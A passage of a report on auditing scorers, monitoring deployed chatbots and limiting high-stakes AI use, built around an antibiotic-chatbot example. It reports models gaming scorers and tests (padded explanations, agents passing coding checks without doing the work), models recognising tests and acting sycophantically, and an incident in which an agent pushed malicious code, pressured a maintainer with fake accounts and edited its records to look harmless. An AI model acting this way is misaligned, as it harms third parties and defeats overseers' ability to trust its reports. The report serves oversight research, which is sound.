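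With the sufficiency scorer, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first run, the scorer gave the trained model 0.940 on new cases, although the model's true score had fallen to 0.667. The scorer that checked only the decision gave almost every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

### How well the audit predicted the damage

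Every scorer with a selection error below 0.1 improved the model, and every scorer above 0.19 made it worse. But Arunkumar and colleagues calculated the selection errors in the table after these runs finished, so their replication, which used different software and two base models, is a fairer test.

In the replication, the sufficiency scorer again produced worse models than the exact scorer in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But a formula fitted to the original runs overestimated the losses. It predicted a loss of 0.311 in the first replication, where the actual loss was 0.084, and 0.389 for the scorer that looked only at the decision, where the actual loss was 0.033. So the audit is better at detecting a dangerous scorer than at estimating how much harm it will do.

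The paper also advises developers to prefer pessimistic scorers, because optimistic ones did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of error, after adjusting for training steps that taught the model nothing. Without the adjustment, the scorer that misread 15% of features did about as much damage in the original runs as the sufficiency scorer, even though it was pessimistic. It did much less in the replication (0.018 compared with 0.083), which gives the advice better support.

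The language model judge passed the audit and did no measurable harm, but it was tested in only one training run. The audit's probes also included padded explanations, which the model later learned to write. Without padded explanations among the probes, the sufficiency scorer would probably have looked much safer.

For the antibiotic chatbot, pharmacists would have to write the probes themselves. They might include an answer that omits the second medicine, one that hides a wrong verdict among disclaimers, and one that reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason. The selection error would apply directly to best-of-N, because it measures mistakes in choosing between drafts, which is what best-of-N does.

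### Credits that a panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues had no exact reference for open questions in medicine and science, so they used a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on rewards from a scorer that checked each answer against a rubric. The scorer was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the panel judged the small model's answers to test questions with the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect the training.

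The researchers looked at newly credited criteria, those that the training scorer accepted at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak scorer, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When they repeated the medical training with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. With the strong scorer, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

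Results on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians, suggest that real quality declined too. The medical model trained with the weak scorer did best at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The weak scorer's rewards did not indicate that training should stop.

The wrong credits fell into three groups. The scorer accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36%), gave credit for something the answer never said (35%), or matched the general topic but not the precise claim (29%). The weak scorer gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three groups occurred in nearly the same proportions. Auditors can therefore write probes for these three mistakes whichever scorer they are testing.

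This study concerns training, in which a model learns to write answers that the scorer wrongly credits. Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so the 25-point rise can't be used to predict what happens when a system draws more drafts. But the scorer will still make the same mistakes. If it accepts an answer about wine and antibiotics because the topic matches, it will do so during selection too, and choosing the top draft out of 64 will favour drafts that it wrongly credits many times.

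*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scorers for robots, proposes a ratio for measuring how much of a gain is real. The ratio is the improvement on the scores of a panel that had no part in the training, divided by the improvement on the training scorer's scores. A ratio of 1 means the panel confirms the whole gain, and a negative ratio means the panel rated the model lower than before. Auditors could use the same ratio for best-of-N by comparing one draft with the best of 64. If the average score rises from 60 to 80 but the pharmacists' average grade rises from 60 to 65, only a quarter of the gain is real.

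### Repairing a scorer with the attacks that beat it

Once auditors find wrong answers that score highly, developers can use them to repair the scorer. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates this for programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a computer task, such as fixing a bug. In a separate audit of 1,860 such tasks, AI agents found ways to get full marks on 22% of them without doing the work.

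The repair starts by moving the scorer to a separate environment, so that the agent being tested cannot tamper with it. Then two agents take turns:

1. A "hacker" reads the scorer's code and tries to get full marks without completing the task.
2. A "fixer" studies the successful attack and changes the scorer, or limits which files the scorer will accept.
3. Three checks test the repair. A reviewer makes sure that the task still means the same thing, known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh agent must be able to solve the task honestly.
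4. If the repair passes, the hacker attacks the new version.

In one task, the hacker defeated several repairs in a row, exploiting a different weakness each time. A single round of repairs would have left most of these weaknesses unfixed.

The researchers used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to repair the scorers for 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, then tested them against stronger models. These are the percentages of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded:

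| Type of attempt | Original scorers | After separation | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without help | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Cheating with published tricks | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Cheating after reading the scorer's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

The repairs worked well against attackers who could not see the code, but an attacker who could read it still succeeded in most attempts. An operator should therefore keep the scorer's code private, but should not rely on it staying secret. Each repair also had to be checked, because without the checks the repaired scorers rejected too much good work and honest success fell to 71.2%.

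This method needs a reliable way to tell cheating from honest solutions. A language model made the final judgement on cheating, although in the separate audit the researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks flagged as exploitable and found no false alarms. For the antibiotic chatbot, an agent could search for dangerous advice that the scorer rates highly, but pharmacists would have to confirm each find and check that good advice still passed after the scorer was repaired.

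### What a clean result can prove

Suppose auditors run *n* independent trials and the scorer makes no serious mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a model had no failures on AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts used in such tests, its failure rate could still be about 0.57%.

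The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred questions made by rewording 30 originals provide less evidence than 300 separate ones, and a model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in real use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the report also gives the number of trials or explains its rounding.

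An ordinary sample can also miss rare flaws that selection makes more common. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is wrong in a way that always gets the top score. A sample of 300 ordinary drafts has only a 26% chance of containing one. If the auditors instead graded 300 winning answers, each chosen from 64 drafts, they would expect to find about 19. The pharmacists would grade the same number of answers, but the chatbot would have to write 19,200 drafts.

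Searching for failures can be more efficient still. In an example from Kaur, a search finds a problem 90% of the time in an unsafe system and 10% of the time in a safe one. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the unsafe system failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000. These rates are made up, and auditors would seldom know the real ones. A search that nearly always finds something, even in safe systems, provides little evidence either way.

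### Judges with the same blind spots

Auditors often use a second language model to check the first because expert time is expensive. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose three judge models each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.1% of wrong answers. But if they share a weakness that makes them accept the same 5% of wrong answers, adding more judges with that weakness will not bring the rate below 5%.

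Mahmoud and colleagues chose panel members from three companies to reduce this risk. They found that the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but they do not rule out blind spots that the panel shares with the scorers. Some shared weaknesses seem likely, since the weak and strong scorers failed in the same proportions.

A weak judge can also make a system look safer than it is. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), one language model audited another's reasoning without knowing the right answer, checking only whether the steps supported the conclusion. The audited model then saw the criticism and could change its answer.

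When GPT-4o judged the results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to respond well to criticism. It abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers, but it corrected 30 more answers than it spoiled. When the stronger GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, it found that Claude had abandoned 33.3% of its correct answers and spoiled 11 more answers than it corrected. Chang and Geng changed their description of the model from "discerning" to "sycophantic", meaning that it gives in to pressure whether or not the criticism is right.

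The paper concludes that weaker judges can hide failures, and recommends using several judges when the stakes are high. The comparison clearly shows that the verdict depended on the judge, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 was right, since a stronger judge can also make mistakes. Two of the five models kept the same description under both judges, and all five are now old.

An auditor who checks a model's reasoning can catch it working out 45 and then answering 50 because the user suggested it, but may miss reasoning that is coherent and wrong. On 51 questions about cause and effect, the models' reasoning had this flaw, so no criticism led any of them to the right answer.

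### Accurate scores for the wrong thing

A scorer can apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong scorer. Three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared answers without the rubrics.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers became more complete (up 1.07) but less factually correct (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91). This is probably because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Longer answers earned more rubric points and contained more false claims. The researchers did not test different rubrics, so they cannot be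 sure the weighting caused the decline.

Even the exact score in the study by Arunkumar and colleagues could mislead when they applied it to a different set of rules. On 80 cases based on real public policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest average score of the six models. It cited nearly every feature, which raised its recall enough to make up for its low precision. The combined score hid this padding, which was visible when precision and recall were examined separately.

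User approval has the same problem. If people prefer a confident answer that permits the wine, a scorer can predict their ratings perfectly and still select dangerous advice. The scorer for political replies correctly picked the most persuasive of 12, but the share of accurate claims fell. Comparing these scorers with more ratings of the same kind would only confirm that they work as designed. To find the problem, auditors need pharmacists or fact-checkers to judge whether the selected answers are true, without seeing the scores or the rubric.

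## Monitoring failures once a system is in use

Even if pharmacists grade every answer in a chatbot audit correctly, they may still not know what the chatbot will tell someone three months later. Monitoring can find failures that appear after release, but only if the operator keeps records that explain them. When harmful answers are rare, most of a monitor's alarms will be false.

### What changes after the audit

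Tools, web pages and the questions people ask all keep changing after an audit. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one recent week were about elections or voting, and that the company expected the share to rise as Election Day approached. An audit that matched that week's use would include only about one election question in every 200.

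A chatbot's answers can also shift during an election campaign. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a study that asked 12 models more than 12,000 election questions and collected over 16 million responses. The responses changed significantly around model updates and election events, so the results of a single test could soon have been out of date.

### Models that recognise a test

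An audit can mislead because models often suspect they are being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some models voiced this suspicion in 17% to 21% of simulated audits. Models can also recognise a test without saying so. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

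Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make simulated tests harder to recognise. In these tests, one model plays the user and the tools while the model under test responds. The researchers had the first model draft four versions of each step and revise each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. That copy then chose the version that looked most like real use.

To measure the effect, they showed the tested model a test transcript and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the test transcript half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time before the changes and 26% afterwards, but Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 2% to 7% and GPT-5.5 from 1% to 6%. The more realistic tests were also further from the behaviour they were meant to examine.

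This problem is probably smaller for factual audits, because a pharmacist's test question about wine can look exactly like a real user's. It is much harder to make a simulated office full of documents and colleagues look real.

### What to record

Suppose a user complains that the chatbot said wine was safe with an antibiotic, and it wasn't. A log of the question and answer would confirm the mistake but not explain it. To find the cause, investigators need a fuller record:

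| What to record | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| Pages retrieved, with their search rank, date and text | Whether a page was wrong or the model misread it |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and scorer | Whether the failure began with an update |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the model searched for the right medicine |
| Every draft and its score | Whether the scorer rejected a correct answer |
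| The answer as the user saw it | Whether the application cut off a warning |
| Later corrections | Which other users received the same mistake |

Operators can easily overlook the rejected drafts. In the original example, five of the eight drafts advised against the wine, but the scorer gave the highest score to the one that called it harmless. An operator who had saved only that draft might spend weeks retraining the model when the problem was in the scorer.

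*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) examines more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. The guides often contained errors, such as a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites the chatbots cited, and those sites appeared to contain AI-written text. An operator that can see which site supplied an error can exclude it from later searches.

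The record should also include the reasoning trace, although Duzan and Stickland (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that the trace may omit what influenced the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

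### A proposal for watching the whole system

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (February 2026) proposes a way to organise such records. It borrows from endpoint detection and response, a computer security practice in which a team continuously watches machines in use and responds when one fails or is attacked. The paper divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer. It then lists 14 kinds of threat, including misinformation and gradual changes in a model's behaviour, and suggests signals to watch for.

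If a web page keeps ranking highly in searches on unrelated subjects, an attacker may have designed it to reach as many users as possible. The operator can detect this pattern only by comparing records from many users. Another warning sign is a tool result of the wrong type. If a field that should contain only "yes" or "no" suddenly holds a long sentence, someone may have planted an instruction there.

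The paper also points to stored answers as a source of misinformation. Some applications save an answer and reuse it when another user asks something similar. One wrong answer about wine could then reach many people, even after the operator corrects the search results.

This position paper argues for monitoring but does not test it, so it does not show how many attacks the signals would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. Some signals look unsuited to medical questions. For example, the paper suggests flagging retrieved text that gives commands. That would flag accurate medical leaflets, which are full of commands such as "do not drink alcohol", and miss a planted page that only states a false fact.

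### Testing public chatbots from outside

Outsiders can monitor a public chatbot by regularly asking it questions. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered every candidate in 63 close races. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October, when the nonprofit's founder published interim results (Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

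In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or outdated. The testers judged that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The risk to a voter therefore depends heavily on which chatbot they use, and the overall figure is a poor guide to it.

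When the testers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, error messages or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Repeated testing also showed a change in the chatbots' sources. Over the whole period, social media supplied 6% of citations and campaign websites 4.6%. In October alone, the chatbots cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. A summer audit would have found a different mix of sources from the one voters saw just before the election.

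Failure rates from different tests are hard to compare. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. The States United Democracy Center instead checked whether ChatGPT and Google AI sent voters to their state's official election website, and found that they did so less than half the time. To tell whether a chatbot is improving, testers should keep the questions and the grading rules the same.

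Outside testers can look up the right answers, but they have to guess what people ask. A company can analyse real conversations to see what people ask for, but someone still has to check whether the answers were right. For example, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations and found that about 0.002% of those in the US broke its election rules, which would be five conversations in a sample of that size.

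### What the records of the July 2026 incident revealed

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* says its investigations found no resulting harm.

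AISI's general network security raised the alarm after detecting unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alarm.

The alarm revealed little about what had happened, but AISI had saved transcripts of every run. Staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. Staff also found that when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless. These edits could have misled an investigator who had access only to the public pages, which is a good reason to keep logs where the system cannot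 alter them.

Saved records also allow experiments. During the incident, Mythos 5 had stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. They recreated the moment before the model submitted the code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

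With 16 such additions, the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A mistaken belief about the maintainer therefore probably doesn't fully explain the attacks. These were simulations, though, and the researchers left out another model, GPT-6 Astra, because it recognised the simulation too often.

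The transcripts also contained many bad arguments. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. A monitor that accepts a model's stated reasons could dismiss a real attack as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the model's behaviour in a separate incident at the company.

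### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's answers is harmful, and a monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmful answers and 99% of harmless ones. Out of a million answers, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless answers, raising 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to review them all. The formula for the share of real alarms also applies to a scorer that accepts or rejects drafts.

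Counting the alarms would not help much either. If the number of harmful answers doubled to 200, the total would rise only from 10,098 to 10,196. An operator could easily miss that change unless people checked a large random sample of the alarms.

A second monitor can remove many of the false alarms. If it is also right 99% of the time and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it will keep about 98 of the real alarms and 100 of the false ones. About half the remaining alarms are then real, and a person could review them in 17 hours. But two language models may make the same mistakes, so the actual improvement could be much smaller.

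An operator can also adjust a monitor to raise fewer alarms, at the risk of missing more failures. To reduce false alarms, AISI repeatedly revised a monitor that detects cheating in its tests. It then used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible for any monitor adjusted in this way.

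### Privacy and cost

A full record of the wine question includes someone's medicines and drinking habits. An operator can protect users by removing identifying details, limiting who may read the originals and deleting records after a fixed time. For the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones.

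These protections can also remove evidence. Redaction might delete the name of the second medicine that explains why an answer was dangerous. Deleting records can do as much harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August 2026. A rule that deleted records after six months would have destroyed the evidence. Those were test records, however, and the case for keeping users' conversations that long is weaker.

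In the same investigation, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set of records that contained the January case. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 150,000 hours, or roughly 80 years of full-time work.

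Storage adds to the cost, since each answer may come with eight drafts, their reasoning traces and dozens of web pages. Saving only a hash of each page takes far less space, but a hash can only show that the page has changed and can't recover the original text. It would be cheaper to keep full records only for answers that set off an alarm and for a random sample of the rest, which is needed because some harmful answers will never set off an alarm.

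### Someone who can act

An alarm is useful only if somebody can respond to it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring for the company's internal systems, followed by a human response. In the July incident, AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alarm. Within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

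The antibiotic chatbot also needs someone on duty who can switch off a search tool or restore an earlier scorer without waiting for the product team's approval. That person cannot shut down the service for every alarm if 99% of them are false. They could hold back a flagged answer while someone checks it, and shut down more of the service only if the failure is confirmed. They should then use the records to find and warn other users who received the same advice.

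Outside testers lack these powers. Gardner's organisation published its October results eight days before the election but could not correct the chatbots or contact people who had already received a wrong deadline.

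## Limiting use where errors are costly

A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot's mistake cannot register afterwards, even if the company quickly corrects the answer. When errors can do this much harm, an operator or a government can restrict what the system does without waiting for an auditor or a monitor to find a fault.

### What makes a use high-stakes

The stakes depend on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether someone is likely to notice in time. A bank payment to the wrong account is serious, but it appears on a statement and the bank may recover the money. A wrong voting deadline does less harm to each person, but the voter may discover the error only when it is too late to vote.

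The number of wrong answers users act on depends heavily on how many they notice. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 100 wrong. Users who notice 90% of its errors before acting on them will act on one wrong answer per 1,000 questions, while users who notice only 10% will act on nine. The 90% rate may be optimistic for specialist questions, since readers in the exam-problem experiment accepted about half of the wrong answers.

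The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, suggests in a framework for its examiners classing AI systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication is not one of the criteria. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may therefore need tighter limits than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same logic, more reasoning time does not make a dangerous use of a chatbot safe, while a harmless use can become dangerous once the chatbot has a payment tool. The framework is guidance and mostly describes what a bank "could" do.

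*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues for setting limits before severe harm occurs, with a margin of safety because risk estimates are so uncertain. An earlier draft covered only dangerous capabilities that someone might misuse. The researchers widened its scope after consultation, partly because they think harm is most likely to come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical fields. They also say that AI-generated misinformation has arguably not yet reached an intolerable level, which makes a general ban hard to justify but does not rule out limits on particular uses.

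### Five kinds of limit

The table applies each kind of limit to the chatbot that answered the question about wine and antibiotics.

| Limit | Example | Earlier failure it contains | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a purpose | The chatbot may not promote medicines or candidates | Replies selected because they persuade | Honest mistakes, and operators who ignore the ban |
| Fewer tools or permissions | It can search and read, but cannot order or pay | Planted instructions that trigger an action | False statements in the text it reads |
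| Required sources | It answers only from official leaflets | Web pages planted for chatbots to find | A leaflet the model misreads, or a second medicine it ignores |
| Refusal when unsure | It refers the user to a pharmacist if its drafts disagree | Extra guesses after longer reasoning | Errors that all the drafts share |
| Approval by a qualified person | A pharmacist reads the answer before the user does | Bad drafts that the scorer overrated | Errors the pharmacist also misses |

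Removing a tool is the most dependable of these limits, because it works even after an attacker has fooled the model. The others work only if a person or program recognises that they apply to the case.

Refusal also needs a threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one costs *c*, and a refusal costs nothing. If the answer is right with probability *p*, answering is better than refusing only when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

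*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%.

Estimating *p* is difficult. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide, since most wrong answers in the experiments on misleading tool results came with a high stated probability. Disagreement among drafts is a more practical signal. In the original example, only five of the eight drafts advised against the wine, so a rule requiring seven to agree would have sent the user to a pharmacist. The rule would not have caught an error that all eight drafts shared.

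### Language models as judges

Law is a good test of these limits because a wrong judgment is serious, hard to reverse and often hard to recognise. A judge has to be open to argument, but the outcome should not depend on which side has the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, first released in April 2026, Suttle and Lillis studied how far a skilled advocate can sway a model that decides cases.

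The researchers used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one of the real judges had dissented in each appeal, so competent experts could disagree about the answer. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates and together wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of each case.

The judges were 20 models or model configurations. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each party. Different advocates wrote the two arguments, which appeared in random order. The judge then had to name the winner, as a court in that country would.

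Because the advocates argued either side at random, a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. If two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of them, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a value of 0.25, the distance from an even split. The average over all pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of trials. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

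Two further tests help to interpret these figures. In one, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. In the other, they recorded how a judge decided with no arguments at all, then gave it a single argument for the opposite side. The table gives percentages for six of the judges:

| Judge model | Average wins for the stronger advocate | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
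|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 60 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more thinking* | 61 | 11 | 7 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69 | 16 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 70 | 26 | 93 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59 | 58 | 82 |

*The last two columns are for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A low score in the first column does not necessarily mean that a judge is independent. GPT-5-nano favoured the stronger advocate less than almost any other judge, but reversing the order changed more than half of its verdicts, about what tossing a coin would produce, and a one-sided argument nearly always persuaded it. It apparently couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was better.

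The evidence on reasoning is weak. With more reasoning, the large commercial models favoured the stronger advocate less in five of six comparisons, but several smaller and open models favoured it more. Only one difference was statistically significant. Size had a clearer effect when judges heard only one side. In that setting, the large commercial models changed their verdicts far less often than the small ones. When judges heard both sides, the results for size were mixed.

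Suttle and Lillis conclude that argument order affects verdicts beyond ordinary randomness. Their evidence is convincing for Claude Sonnet but less so for Gemini. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual verdict 92% of the time. A judge that consistent will disagree with itself in between 8% and 15% of repeated trials, and the 11% in the table is within that range. Claude gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so randomness would change at most 6% of its verdicts, well below the 18% that changed.

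The judges responded to legal substance to some extent. When two copies of the same advocate model argued against each other and only one had a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But the judges may also have rewarded something that people do not. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are an unreliable standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

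As judges, all four Qwen settings favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A law firm that knew which model would decide a case could use best-of-N selection, drafting dozens of submissions, scoring them with the same model and filing the one that scored highest.

Claude Sonnet reversed its earlier verdict in 55% of trials when the prompt included that verdict followed by a user's argument for the other side, compared with 11% when the prompt included only the argument. A clerk who argues with the model in a chat may therefore get a less independent opinion than one who starts a new chat with both parties' submissions.

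The study cannot show whether the models would decide worse than a court, because it has no human judges for comparison and its cases have no agreed right answers. It does support some specific limits. A court could let a model summarise both submissions but not recommend a winner. If the court wanted a recommendation, it could run each case with the submissions in both orders and discard any verdict that changed. That would remove the least stable results, but the better advocate would still have an advantage.

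### What EU law restricts

The European Union's AI Act bans AI for some purposes and sets conditions on high-risk uses. Its ban on manipulation, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To be banned, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or be intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

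The ban doesn't cover a chatbot that misreads a page about wine, because the chatbot uses no manipulative technique. It probably would cover a supplement seller's chatbot that invented clinical trials to talk people out of taking their antibiotics. Political persuasion is harder to classify, especially when a chatbot misleads with true statements, because a court would have to decide whether a changed vote counts as significant harm.

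The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, but excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as campaign-organising software. The list also includes systems that help courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, which would cover the judge models if a court adopted them. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible.

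The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, so a campaign there could use a persuasive chatbot before the high-risk duties take effect, though the ban on manipulation would still apply to it.

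The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most powerful models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. This covers distorting beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, or among people who make high-stakes decisions, so a single wrong answer about medicine would not count. The code also mentions that evaluators can adjust test-time computation and tools to bring out what a model can do.

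The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This leaves a gap, because computation at answer time does not count towards that figure. The small Llama model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o by choosing among 12 replies is far below the threshold.

### What the US auditors will examine

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

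The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board review by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

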